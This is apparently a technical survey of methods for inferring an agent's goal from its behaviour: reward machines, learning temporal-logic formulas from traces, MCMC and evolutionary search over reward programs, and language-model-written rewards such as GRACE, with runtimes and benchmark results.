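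A single incorrect negative example can exclude the true machine. The search would then add nodes until some larger machine satisfied the false constraint, and the investigator would get a goal with distinctions that the agent doesn't make. She can require a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance, but with many pairs a few errors are still likely. If her test wrongly finds a difference once in 1,000 times, 100,000 pairs with no real difference would give about 100 false constraints. A stricter test misses some real differences, but this only leaves more machines on the list. Since she wants to be sure of keeping the true goal, it is better for the test to be too strict than too lenient.

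Earlier methods that observe rewards have a similar weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider criticise existing algorithms for assuming that rewards are noise-free. If the same label sequence is followed by a reward of 0.9 once and 1.1 another time, no ordinary reward machine can reproduce both. They introduce machines whose rewards can vary at random, and again use constraint solving to find the smallest one.

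In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, the journal version of their first paper, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) extend the results to demonstrations of an optimal policy. They add examples with a continuous robotic arm and with data from experiments on mice. According to the 2026 paper, this version includes a statistical treatment that tolerates estimation errors, but the 2026 paper again assumes that the policy is known exactly. It describes its method as a foundational step and not yet a complete practical solution.

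An investigator would need at least 38 million nine-step recordings to see each of the 382,000 cell histories at a depth of 9 a hundred times, and many more in practice because some histories are rare. She gets no constraints from histories she has seen too few times, so her list of rivals will be longer than it would be with the exact policy.

### What a finished search establishes

After the patrol search with known labels, an investigator can say that no other reward machine with at most four nodes, reading room labels and ignoring repeated ones, has transitions that fit this agent's policy in this grid. The solver took less than a second to support this strong claim, but the search was easy because the patrol agent behaves differently in every node.

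The stacking task with a forbidden configuration is less favourable, because the robot acts at random after building a and then b, and also after passing through d. With γ = 0.9, the reward of 1 at every step after success is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The true machine uses separate nodes for the two endings, but a machine with three nodes can merge them. The smaller machine gives a single reward of 10 when the robot reaches b, 0.2 when it reaches d, and nothing afterwards. The robot's choices have the same total values under both machines, so it behaves the same way.

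Shehab and colleagues report more than 1,000 four-node machines, but this count overstates the number of rival goals. If a three-node machine fits, it will still fit after the solver adds a copy of one of its nodes, or adds a node that the machine never enters, with any transitions out of it. The solver can also set the transitions between the two endings in many ways, because they don't affect the behaviour. To count rival goals, the investigator would have to group the machines by the rewards they give, as she does with equivalent programs.

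The list would also keep the 2026 method from stopping, because the method stops only once all the solutions are renamings of one machine. With four nodes allowed, that never happens here, however long the histories are. Shehab and colleagues suggest testing instead whether the remaining machines are policy-equivalent, but leave this for future work.

Some of the differences could matter in another environment, such as one with a switch that turns the robot off. Apart from the bonus for random choices, a robot that has received its single reward of 10 loses nothing by pressing the switch, while a robot that receives 1 at every step loses all its future rewards. An investigator who stopped at the smallest machine would wrongly expect the robot to be indifferent to the switch after building b. If she can add the switch herself, the robot's behaviour will reveal the mistake. Under the true machine,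 it avoids the switch more strongly after succeeding than after failing, and that difference is a negative example that rules out every machine in which the two endings share a node.

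## Measured runtimes for learning temporal-logic goals from traces

Researchers have timed searches for temporal formulas on far more problems than searches for reward machines. But nearly all these timings come from an easier task, in which someone has already sorted the traces (the sequences of labels along trajectories) into successes and failures. The timings show how well the search scales, but they understate the runtime for an investigator who has to infer an agent's goal only by watching it.

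### Sorting successes from failures

*A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a robot that empties office wastebins into a container. Each cell belongs to the office (o), the hallway (h), the container (c) or a wet area (w). Three temporal operators are enough to state the goal: F ("eventually"), G ("always") and X ("at the next step").

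`F (o and F X c) and G ¬w`

The robot must reach the office, reach the container at some later step, and never enter the wet area. The formula has ten symbols. The learner doesn't see it, and receives only these traces:

| Trace | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| hhhhohch | success | |
| hhhhchohh | failure | container before office |
| hhhhhowchhh | failure | enters the wet area |
| hhhhhwowcww | failure | enters the wet area |

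The learner has to find a short formula that is true of every success and false of every failure. The goal formula qualifies, but so does `X X X X o`, which has only five symbols and is true if the robot is in the office at the fifth step. A learner that returns the shortest formula would therefore not return the goal formula. It needs additional successes in which the robot reaches the office at other times.

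Researchers usually build a benchmark by generating traces that satisfy or violate a known formula, and count a task as solved if the learner finds any formula that separates the two sets. A learner can therefore solve a task without recovering the original formula.

More traces, longer traces and longer formulas all make a task larger, but longer formulas add the most work. In the patrol task's temporal grammar, at a length of 11 symbols, each extra symbol multiplies the number of candidates by about 7.5.

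### The learners and their timings

In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) solved this problem with a SAT solver. Their encoding has n slots, one for each part of the formula. The solver chooses a symbol for each slot and the earlier slots it applies to. For each slot and each position in each trace, a yes/no variable records whether that part of the formula is true there. With ten slots, the four traces above need 390 of these variables. As in the search for reward machines, the program increases n until a formula fits, which guarantees that the formula is the shortest possible. It can then look for other formulas that fit.

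This encoding grows in proportion to the number of traces and the cube of their length. Neider and Gavran tested it on 192 sets of traces. Each trace was infinite but ended in a loop, so ten labels could describe it. The solver frequently ran out of time on sets of more than about 200 traces. A second version runs the solver on small subsets and joins the resulting formulas into a decision tree. With its best settings, it finished all 192 sets in an average of 21 seconds each, but its formulas were 1.41 times as long on average.

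Raha and colleagues' tool, Scarlet, handles more traces and longer formulas but covers fewer goals, because it leaves out "until" and cannot put "eventually" inside "always" or the reverse. It first builds formulas that fix an order of events, such as `F (o and F X c)`, using the traces to decide which extensions are worth trying. It then joins the most promising formulas with "and" and "or".

On 256 sets of 50 to 2,000 traces, each 8 to 15 steps long, Scarlet reached the 900-second limit 13 times, and Neider and Gavran's SAT learner reached it 85 times. Most of the goals were short, though. On the 170 sets that Scarlet and both competitors finished, no formula had more than seven symbols. Scarlet's formula was longer than the others' on 20 of those sets, because Scarlet doesn't guarantee the shortest formula.

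Raha and colleagues also tested Scarlet on goals that require the robot to visit several places, varying one factor at a time. Its runtime rose almost linearly with the number of traces, quadratically with their length and almost exponentially with the size of the formula. With three places and traces of ten steps, Scarlet handled 50,000 traces if the robot could visit the places in any order, but failed with 6,000 or more if the order was fixed, although both formulas have eight symbols.

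When the goal was to visit five places in any order, Scarlet found the original 14-symbol formula in 0.7 seconds on average, then searched for a shorter one until it ran out of time at 15 minutes. The first result is enough for someone who only needs a formula that fits, but the search did not establish that no shorter formula fits.

Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024), in *LTL learning on GPUs*, went back to enumeration and ran it on a graphics processor, which can apply the same operation to many pieces of data at once. For each formula and trace, their learner stores a row of bits that record whether the formula is true from each position onwards. In the successful trace above, `c` gives 00000010. Shifting the row one place to the left gives 00000100, the row for `X c`. For `F c`, the learner combines the row with a copy of itself shifted by one place, then does the same with two places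 and four:

00000010 → 00000110 → 00011110 → 11111110

A trace of 64 steps needs six such shifts instead of 63, so the time per check grows only with the logarithm of the trace's length, whereas in earlier learners it grew at least quadratically. Valizadeh and colleagues report that their learner handles at least 2,048 times as many traces as existing learners and is on average at least 46 times as fast. In the patrol grammar, a 46-fold speed-up lets the search reach formulas about two symbols longer in the same time.

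To handle so many traces, the learner splits them into smaller sets, solves each separately and joins the results. It also saves memory by randomly discarding some formulas that are not duplicates. With either step, the learner can no longer guarantee the shortest formula. Valizadeh and colleagues call their learner complete because it returns some fitting formula for every input. An investigator making claims about rival goals needs a much stronger form of completeness.

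Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, concentrate on longer formulas. Their tool, Bolt, runs on an ordinary processor and works as follows:

1. It enumerates the formulas of up to eight symbols, keeping one from each group that has the same rows of bits on all the traces.
2. If none of them fits, it joins the stored formulas with "and" and "or", keeping only the 100 best combinations of each length.
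3. If that fails too, it splits the traces into smaller sets, solves those and joins the results.

The second step is a version of the set cover problem, which is to cover a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Each stored formula covers the traces it is true of, and the combination has to cover all the successes and none of the failures. In this step Bolt needs only one bit per trace, to record whether a formula is true of the whole trace, so it can examine much longer formulas with the same amount of memory.

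Bathie and colleagues assembled 15,595 tasks from ten families, with traces of 16, 32 or 64 steps, and set a limit of 60 seconds per task. The table gives the totals and the figures for five of the families. The times are averages over the tasks that Bolt solved, so they exclude the hardest ones.

| Formulas behind the tasks | Tasks | Solved by Scarlet | Solved by Bolt | Bolt's average time (seconds) |
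|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in a fixed order | 1,256 | 532 | 1,182 | 8.56 |
| Events in any order | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 | 3.69 |
| Chains of "until" | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 | 0.28 |
| One success, with near-copies as failures | 500 | 3 | 304 | 5.93 |
| The game of Nim | 63 | 23 | 22 | under 0.01 |
| All ten families | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 | 2.05 |

The GPU learner could run only on the 11,038 tasks with traces shorter than 64 steps. It solved 10,948 of them, and Bolt solved 10,259. But in some task families, such as Nim, Bolt either finds a formula almost at once or doesn't find one at all.

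Two other recent papers study slightly different tasks. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) lets the user add constraints on the formula, but as with a sketch, this is a problem if the user doesn't know the agent's goal. *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (2026) times a search for queries over trajectories that includes 25 rounds of active learning, in which the program chooses the examples the user should label next. For one query, a graphics processor and better pruning of candidates cut the total time from 8,460 seconds to 174.

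### What a solved task says about rival goals

If Bolt reaches its second step, no formula of up to eight symbols fits the traces, because the first step drops only duplicates. This is true whatever formula Bolt eventually returns. For longer formulas, an investigator can't say which ones Bolt has ruled out.

The patrol formula, `F (A and F (B and F (C and F D)))`, has 11 symbols, so the first step stops before reaching it. The second step can't produce it either, because it only joins formulas with "and" and "or", and the outermost operator here is "eventually". Bolt could instead join two formulas of eight symbols, one for visiting A, B and C in order and one for visiting B, C and D in order. An agent that visits B, C, D, A, B and C in that order satisfies both without completing the patrol. Unless the failures include a trace like this, the combination may fit every trace, and Bolt would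 count the task as solved.

Bolt's method of removing duplicates also makes it unsuitable for listing rival goals. Its second step treats two formulas as duplicates if they are true of the same traces. Every formula that fits is true of all the successes and none of the failures, so all the rival goals count as duplicates of one another. This is harmless when the user wants a single formula. For a list, Neider and Gavran's SAT learner is a better choice because it can keep looking for different formulas, though it handles far fewer traces.

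### Why an observed agent is a harder case

An agent pursuing its goal doesn't supply traces marked as failures. If the learner has only the bin-emptying robot's successful trace, the formula `h` fits because the robot starts in the hallway. Formulas that are true of every possible trace also fit, much as constant rewards pass a simple test of optimality.

A person could supply the missing labels, but someone who can label an unfamiliar agent's behaviour as acceptable or not already knows a good deal about its goal. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) infers a probability for each formula from demonstrations labelled this way. The formulas combine conditions that must always hold, subtasks the robot must complete, and the order of those subtasks.

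Another option is to generate random trajectories and treat them as failures. Some of them may satisfy the goal by accident, and an exact search would then rule out the true formula. A version of Scarlet tolerates a set share of wrongly labelled traces, and Raha and colleagues tested it at 1%, 5% and 10%. But the learner would still accept any formula that merely separates the agent from a random walker, as `has_coffee` largely did in the coffee task.

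The learners also do no planning and only check each formula against the recorded traces. The patrol grammar has about a million formulas of up to eight symbols. Planning for all of them would take 17 minutes on a small grid, at the earlier estimate of a millisecond each, and 28 hours on the 40-by-40 grid, at a tenth of a second each. Planning for all 416 million formulas of up to 11 symbols would take nearly five days on the small grid and 1.3 years on the large one, even without the extra states needed to track progress through each formula.

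### Learning from successes alone

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) infers a goal without examples of failure by comparing the demonstrations with random behaviour. The goal is a specification, meaning a yes/no condition on a whole trajectory. Demonstrations are good evidence for a specification if they satisfy it and random actions rarely do.

In the paper's example, a robot moves over a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and recharging tiles. It must recharge, avoid lava, and not recharge while wet. The formulas describe the trajectory so far, using operators such as "has always been true" and "was true at some point". The grammar contains 930 candidate specifications after trivially false ones are removed. One requires the robot to get wet before it enters lava.

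Suppose random actions avoid lava in 40% of episodes, reach a recharging tile in 30% and do both in 10%. Suppose too that an agent with a goal always achieves it but otherwise acts at random. Three demonstrations that each do both are then 1/0.1³ = 1,000 times as likely under the joint goal as under random behaviour, compared with 37 times for "recharge" alone and about 16 times for "avoid lava" alone. The joint goal therefore explains them best.

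Some specifications include others. For example, "avoid lava" includes the joint goal of recharging and avoiding lava, because every trajectory that meets the joint goal also avoids lava. The researchers used a SAT solver to find these relations among the 930 candidates, and the resulting order lets the search skip many of them. If all the demonstrations satisfy the joint goal, they also satisfy "avoid lava" and "recharge". Random actions satisfy those weaker goals at least as often as the joint goal, so neither can explain the demonstrations better. If a demonstration enters lava, it violates "avoid lava" and every stricter specification that "avoid lava" includes, so those need no separate check.

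A search for the most likely specification can safely skip the weaker goals, but they are still possible explanations of the behaviour. A robot that only wants to recharge will also avoid lava if there is none on its route. In the example above, the joint goal fits 27 times as well as "recharge" alone, which is strong evidence for the joint goal but doesn't rule out "recharge". An investigator who wants a list of alternative explanations therefore has to score the skipped specifications too.

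This way of scoring also favours overly specific goals. A specification that only the demonstrated routes satisfy would easily outscore the joint goal, because random actions almost never produce exactly those routes. A small grammar may not express such a specification, and a prior that favours short formulas makes it less likely. As the grammar grows, the conclusion depends more on that prior.

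Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, replaced this comparison with a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which models how the agent chooses its actions as the episode unfolds. A naive computation takes time exponential in the length of the episode. With four actions, a ten-step episode has about a million possible action sequences. They made the time polynomial by representing the unfolded MDP as a binary decision diagram, a graph that stores repeated parts only once. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues guessed the missing labelled examples, sampled automata consistent with them, and reported identifying a task from one or two demonstrations.

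### Goals written as regular expressions

A regular expression describes sequences by order, choice and repetition. One round of the patrol is `.*A.*B.*C.*D.*`, where a dot stands for any label and a star means the item before it occurs zero or more times. Every regular expression has an equivalent finite automaton, so a reward machine can reward the agent when its trace matches the expression.

Neider and Gavran note that regular expressions can describe more sets of sequences than linear temporal logic can. For example, `(ABCDABCD)*` matches only an even number of rounds of `ABCD`, which no linear temporal logic formula can require. Bathie and colleagues suggest that their set cover method would also work for regular expressions, so an investigator might be able to search for goals written this way with similar tools.

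A short regular expression can correspond to a large reward machine. The expression `.*A..` matches any trace whose third label from the end is A. The smallest deterministic automaton for it needs eight nodes, because it has to track which of the last three labels were A. A complete search of reward machines with up to four nodes would miss this goal, while a search of short regular expressions would reach it early. Anyone who claims to have ruled out every goal up to some length therefore has to say which notation they used to measure length.

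## Sampling and evolving reward programs instead of enumerating them

A complete search is very slow for longer programs, so many researchers score only some candidates and use the scores to choose which to try next. Some use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves at random from one program to a similar one, and others use genetic programming, which recombines the best programs found so far. Both methods can find programs far too long to reach by enumeration, but neither can rule out a better program that it never tried.

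### One step of Metropolis–Hastings

Metropolis–Hastings, a standard MCMC method, needs a prior probability for every program, which a probabilistic grammar can supply. In the yes/no version of the toy grammar, suppose `and`, `or` and the three predicates each have probability 0.2. A program with k symbols then has a prior of 0.2ᵏ. Adding an operator also adds a leaf, so it divides the prior by 25.

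In the corridor from the planning example, put coffee three steps from the office. A robot starts two steps from the office, steps left to fetch the coffee, and then walks right to the office, where the episode ends. There are no decorations. If the sampler is currently at `at_office and nothing_broken`, one step might go as follows:

1. It picks one of the program's three symbols at random, here `nothing_broken`. If it had picked the operator, it would have taken the operands too.
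2. It deletes that part and grows a new one from the grammar, here `has_coffee`.
3. It scores the new program by prior times likelihood. Both programs have three symbols, so their priors are equal. With α = 10, a robot that only wants to reach the office steps left at the start with probability 15%, and one that wants to bring coffee does so with probability 80%. The later steps are equally likely under both programs, so the new score is 5.2 times the old one.
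4. It accepts the new program because the score rose. It would accept the opposite change with probability 1/5.2, or 19%, and otherwise stay where it was.

When a change alters the program's length, the sampler also has to correct for how often it proposes each change. With this way of regrowing programs, the priors cancel, and it accepts with probability

min(1, likelihood ratio × old number of symbols / new number of symbols)

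In the long run, the sampler visits each program in proportion to its posterior probability, which is proportional to prior times likelihood. `at_office and has_coffee` has 1/25 of the prior of `at_office` but 5.2 times the likelihood, so the sampler would visit `at_office` about five times as often. With three such trajectories, the likelihood ratio rises to 142, and the sampler would visit `at_office and has_coffee` nearly six times as often as `at_office`.

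### Evolving a population

Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, scores them all, and makes the next generation mostly from the best. Mutation regenerates part of one program, much like a Metropolis–Hastings proposal. Crossover swaps parts between two programs. For example, swapping the last predicate of `at_office and nothing_broken` with the first of `has_coffee or nothing_broken` gives `at_office and has_coffee`, along with the useless `nothing_broken or nothing_broken`. The number of copies of a program in the population doesn't measure its probability.

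### Counting the candidates scored

Scoring a candidate usually requires planning, whichever method proposed it, so the fairest way to compare searches is to count the candidates each one scores before finding a good one. If each run scores N candidates and a share s of the runs succeed, the search scores roughly N/s candidates per success.

For short programs, random draws alone need no fewer candidates than enumeration. The shortest programs for the full coffee goal, including `nothing_broken`, have five symbols, and there are 12 of them. Their combined prior probability is 12 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.4%, so independent draws from the grammar would take about 260 candidates on average to produce one. Enumeration would need at most 237, the number of yes/no programs with five symbols or fewer. A sampler can need fewer candidates only if it uses the scores of earlier ones to guide it towards good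 programs.

Davidson and colleagues compared evolutionary search with direct sampling in their work on inventing games. Their search ran for 8,192 generations with 750 attempted changes in each, or about 6.1 million candidates. It sorted games into 2,000 categories and kept the best game in each. Drawing the same number of games straight from the grammar filled fewer categories and produced lower scores. But their score, a weighted sum of many features of the program's text, rewards partial improvements, which a test of an agent's behaviour may not do.

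### When small edits help

Local search works well if small improvements to a program also improve its score, but under a strict test of optimality they often don't. A robot that makes a detour for coffee rules out both `at_office` and `has_coffee or nothing_broken`. The two programs get the same score, even though `at_office` is one edit away from a goal that fits, so a sampler has to make random edits until it finds a program that fits completely.

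*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) replaced the yes/no score for temporal formulas with a graded one. This "violation cost" is the smallest discounted number of time steps one must delete from a trajectory to make the rest satisfy the formula. If a room is clean at every step but one, "the room is always clean" has a small violation cost, whereas its yes/no score would be the same as if the room were never clean.

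Even with a graded score, the search can get stuck when several parts of a program have to change together. Suppose a sampler has a reward machine with nodes u₀ and u₁ that stays in u₀ and rewards reaching the office. To turn it into the coffee machine, the sampler has to (1) make coffee lead to u₁, (2) reward reaching the office in u₁, and (3) stop rewarding it in u₀. In the corridor example, change 1 or 3 alone makes the behaviour less likely, and change 2 alone does not affect its likelihood. The sampler can avoid worsening the fit by making the changes in the order 2, 1, 3, but the fit improves only after the last change.

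In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) inferred reward machines from behaviour alone. Their sampler got stuck in local optima when it changed one transition or reward at a time, so they gave every entry a probability of changing at each step, which started at one half and fell to about one in twelve or sixteen. They also used simulated annealing, which accepts many bad changes at first and fewer as a temperature parameter falls.

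van Wieringen (2021), in *Comparative analysis of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm*, a bachelor's thesis on ordinary program synthesis, gives a small illustration of how much the score matters. When the score counted the steps a robot still needed to deliver a ball, Metropolis–Hastings and a best-first search both solved all 250 tasks. On drawing tasks, where moving the cursor never changed the score, Metropolis–Hastings did much worse than the best-first search, which tried several instructions at once.

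### Searches for an agent's goal

The studies below differ too much in their environments and measures of success to be ranked, but the table shows how small the tests have been.

| Study | Environment | Goals considered | Candidates scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topper and colleagues | three grid worlds | reward machines with 3 or 4 nodes | 3 runs of 1,000 to 10,000 per task | agents trained on the best machine matched or beat the demonstrator |
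| Kasenberg and Scheutz | 2 states | formulas beginning with "always" | 20 runs of about 5,000 | true formula among the best in all 20 runs |
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | 77 states | formulas beginning with "always" | 20 runs of about 5,000 | true formula never among the best |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | 8-by-8 grid | automata that require recharging and avoiding lava | fewer than 6 | a probable automaton, close to the true one |
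| *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* | open area with five threats and five places to visit | combinations of three templates | 10,000 | true formula in the top five with 10 or more demonstrations |

Topper and colleagues gave their sampler the true number of nodes and the set of possible reward values. That still left millions of possible reward machines, so the 30,000 candidates sampled for the largest task were a small share. In that task, bringing weak coffee to the office earns 1 and bringing strong coffee earns 2. The agent trained on the inferred reward machine earned the maximum of 2.0 on average, compared with 1.37 for the deliberately noisy demonstrator. The researchers kept the highest-scoring machine from three runs, so the result doesn't show how often a single run succeeds. As with Zhou and Li's programs, a reward that trains good agents may differ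 from the demonstrator's own.

Kasenberg and Scheutz's search succeeded in all 20 runs, but it was an easy search. The agent can try to reach a good state, which works 1% of the time, and its goal is "always good". That formula has two symbols, and the grammar has only two others of the same form, "always true" and "always false". The result is therefore better evidence about the score than about the search. When they scored formulas against the states the agent reached rather than its choices, "always false" scored best in 18 of the 20 runs, because the agent had nearly always failed.

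In their larger task, a robot vacuums a room and recharges its battery. The search generated the true formula, which says that the robot always keeps vacuuming until the room is clean. But "the room is always eventually clean" was shorter and fitted better, so the true formula was left out of the final list. Searching for longer would not have changed that. A run took about nine hours, or nearly seven seconds per candidate, although the environment has only 77 states.

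Demonstration-informed specification search (Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues) edits examples instead of the program's text. Suppose the robot slips into water, visits a drying tile and only then recharges, while the current guess is "avoid lava and recharge". Going straight to the recharging tile would have satisfied that guess, so the detour is surprising. The method labels the direct route a failure and uses a SAT solver to list the 20 smallest automata that agree with all the labels so far. It draws one of these, favouring small ones, and scores it by its size plus the surprise (the negative logarithm of the demonstrations' likelihood). It then uses a simulated-annealing rule to keep or reject the new label. A single label can lead to a very different automaton, so the sampler doesn't have to pass through a series of poor ones.

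The researchers counted every automaton drawn, including repeats. With one incomplete demonstration, and with lava and recharging built into the grammar, the method found a probable automaton in fewer than six draws. With two complete demonstrations and neither concept built in, its biggest improvement came at about the fifteenth draw. Both searches found good automata after far fewer draws than enumeration by size. The difference in total running time was smaller in the harder case, at 542 seconds against 617 for enumeration, and most of that time went into planning. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) repeated the experiment with another method for finding automata that agree with the labels.

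*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* shows why a fixed number of samples is attractive. Its sampler took 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50, while a breadth-first search over a related logic took 33 minutes with three clauses and hadn't finished after 24 hours with five. But a complete search of the sampler's own templates was feasible. With five threats, five places and orders made of separate chains, the templates allow 32 × 32 × 501 = 513,024 formulas, of which the sampler can have visited at most about 2%. Scoring them all would have taken about nine hours at the speed the sampler achieved with five demonstrations.

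Davidson, Todd and colleagues, in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, tested how well programs written by people explain behaviour, without searching for new ones. Participants invented goals for a game in which each attempt is a single launch of a ball, then recorded at least six attempts. A launch could have any of 100 power settings and 360 angles, so the researchers could simulate all 36,000 launches and score each under every goal. They smoothed the scores so that near misses also counted as evidence for a goal. The method then used the recorded launches to pick the right goal from between two and eight written for the same game level, and it beat chance for every number of goals. Since the right goal was always on the list, these results don't show whether a search could have found it, a question Davidson and colleagues leave to future work.

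### What a sampler that stops has not ruled out

If a sampler stops without finding a rival goal of the same length, one may still exist. Suppose an investigator draws 10,000 programs independently from the toy grammar. Any particular program with five symbols has a 4% chance of never appearing, and one with nine symbols has a 99.5% chance. Even a million draws would miss the nine-symbol program 60% of the time. These chances are harder to work out for Metropolis–Hastings, because each program depends on the one before it.

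The master's thesis *Applications of Probabilistic Programming* (2016) describes programs that its grammar could produce but its sampler never found.

A rival found by sampling is as real as one found by a complete search. In the experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, many automata had exactly the same score. They differed on what the robot may do after visiting one kind of tile, and the grid and the 15-step limit left almost no chance to observe that behaviour. Two such automata are enough to show that the demonstrations don't determine the goal, but the investigator can't tell from the sample how many others exist.

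### The reply from the posterior

A defender of sampling can answer that the investigator doesn't need to rule out every program. If the sampler has mixed, meaning it has run long enough to visit programs in proportion to their posterior probability, a program it never visited is probably a poor explanation. A rival with 0.1% of the posterior should appear about ten times in 10,000 independent samples. The investigator would also learn how probable each rival is, which she couldn't learn from a list of consistent programs.

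This reply applies only to methods that sample from a posterior over programs, which *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (2019) distinguishes from using MCMC to look for a single best program. Topper et al. and Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. use simulated annealing to look for the best program, so the number of visits to a program doesn't measure its probability in their searches. The same is true of genetic programming.

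Even a perfect sampler can miss reward programs that a complete search would find, because it rarely draws improbable ones. In the toy grammar, a rival that fits equally well but has four more operators gets 1/390,625 of the probability, so 10,000 samples would almost certainly miss it. Whether it counts as a serious rival depends on how much the investigator trusts a prior that favours short programs. In one scenario in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, the sampler recovered the exact specification under one prior over the order of visits, but not under another, even with 30 demonstrations.

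The investigator also has to show that the sampler has mixed. A common check is to run it several times from different starting points and see whether the runs agree, but they can agree because they have all missed the same goal. Suppose two goals are equally probable, but 99% of runs settle on one and never leave it. Three runs would all settle on that goal 97% of the time, and 20 runs would 82% of the time. This problem is likely when goals differ in several parts at once, like the two reward machines above.

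*Learning Probabilistic Programs* (2014) uses MCMC to sample programs and states that, in finite time, the effect of MCMC is "more-or-less that of stochastic search". On a small grammar, an investigator could compare the sampler's results with a full enumeration, but the enumeration would make the sampler unnecessary. Passing that test would be little evidence that the sampler works on longer programs, where more parts may have to change together.

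She can combine the methods by enumerating goals up to the longest practical length and sampling longer ones. She could then say that she has listed every goal up to that length that fits the agent's behaviour, but only some examples of longer ones.

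## Beyond grid worlds: continuous control, phone screens and pixels

Planning for every candidate works only if a computer can go through all of an environment's states, which it can't do for a walking robot or a phone. The state of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, consists of 11 numbers. If each could take ten values, there would be 10¹¹ states. With ten actions and one outcome per action, a sweep of value iteration would take nearly three hours at 100 million small steps a second, so testing one candidate with 66 sweeps would take more than a week. There are far more possible images, because a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. A SAT solver can't have a variable for every pair of label and image, as it can for every pair of label and cell in the patrol grid.

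Some researchers therefore give up planning and have a language model write whole reward programs, which they check against recorded states. Others keep the reward program small and use a vision system to work out which of its predicates are true.

### How GRACE writes and corrects a reward

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues at Apple presented *GRACE* at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their method needs demonstrations from an expert and some trajectories from an agent that acts at random. It then works as follows:

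1. A language model reads some of the demonstrations and writes a first set of reward functions in Python.
2. The method runs each function on the recorded states and computes its fitness, which is high if expert states get high rewards and other states get low ones.
3. It picks functions at random, favouring the fitter ones. For each, it sends the model the code, a sample of states that the function scored badly and the rewards it gave them. The model writes a corrected version.
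4. It keeps the fittest of the old and new functions and goes back to step 2, for up to 100 generations.
5. If the recorded states aren't enough, an agent trains on the best function for a limited time. Its trajectories join the non-expert ones, and the search resumes.

The fitness formula comes from AIRL, an established method that learns a neural network as the reward. It turns a reward r(s) into a probability that the state came from the expert:

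D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes the recorded action. The fitness is the average of log D(s) over expert states plus the average of log(1 − D(s)) over the others. Suppose π(a | s) is 0.25. A function that gives a reward of 2 to a non-expert state gets −3.4 for that state. If the model corrects the code so that the state earns −3, the score improves to −0.18.

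This is a classifier's test, so in the coffee task `has_coffee` could score higher than the true goal. Step 5 can correct such mistakes, because it shows the language model that its function gives high rewards to a robot that never delivers the coffee. But Sapora and colleagues used this step only for their simulated robots. In the mazes and on the phone, the non-expert states all came from the initial data.

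### What 2,000 model calls buy

On the robot tasks, the search took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task with either GPT-4o or Qwen3-Coder-30B, which is consistent with 20 new functions in each of 100 generations. In runs where one function had to cover several tasks, the search reached high fitness in fewer than 100 generations. Scoring a function takes little computation because it only has to run on stored states. The robot tasks also involved ten rounds of adding data from an agent in training, which the call count doesn't include.

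These programs are far longer than any that enumeration could reach. The published reward for Hopper is a sum of 14 terms, each with a minimum or maximum, a multiplication, and an addition or subtraction, for a total of 42 operators. Even the toy grammar, with three operators and five leaves, has about 5 × 10⁷² programs with 42 operators. The published reward for setting a timer on a phone is about 220 lines of Python.

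People can read these programs, but not always easily. The Hopper function identifies features of the robot's state only by number. One line has the comment "Bonus for negative feature 0", which would mislead an investigator because the line is a penalty. It adds twice the smaller of zero and feature 0, so a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2. The function as a whole penalises feature 0 for moving away from zero in either direction.

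### Results in mazes

BabyAI is a set of small mazes in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". The mazes are still grid worlds, but they contain doors, keys, boxes and balls in several colours. Sapora and colleagues used 20 levels. For each level, they collected about 500 expert trajectories from a program that solves the mazes and about 500 from an untrained agent. They gave the search at most 16 of these trajectories and used the rest for testing.

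With eight trajectories of each kind, the average test accuracy across the 20 levels was 1.0, meaning that the functions gave every expert state a higher reward than every other state. The researchers then trained agents on the functions for ten million steps and compared them with agents trained on the environment's own reward and with GAIL, a standard method that trains a neural network to recognise the expert. The table gives success rates for some of the levels.

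| Level | Environment's own reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door in a given location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Sort two balls into two rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
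| Average of all 20 levels | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

On seven of the 20 levels, agents trained with GRACE succeeded less than half the time. On six of these, agents trained on the environment's own reward scored no higher than 0.31, so those failures are better evidence about the training than about the inferred reward. On the seventh, the level with the matching door, the environment's own reward gave a higher score. GRACE's low score there could come from a wrong goal or from a correct one that is hard to learn from. With the two doors, for example, agents got stuck on a correct reward until the researchers asked the language model for rewards that rise steadily along the expert's path.

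GRACE had an advantage over GAIL in this comparison because its functions read an array that already gives the type and colour of the object in each cell. GAIL had 2,000 expert trajectories per level, but its reward model had to learn to recognise objects such as doors from images.

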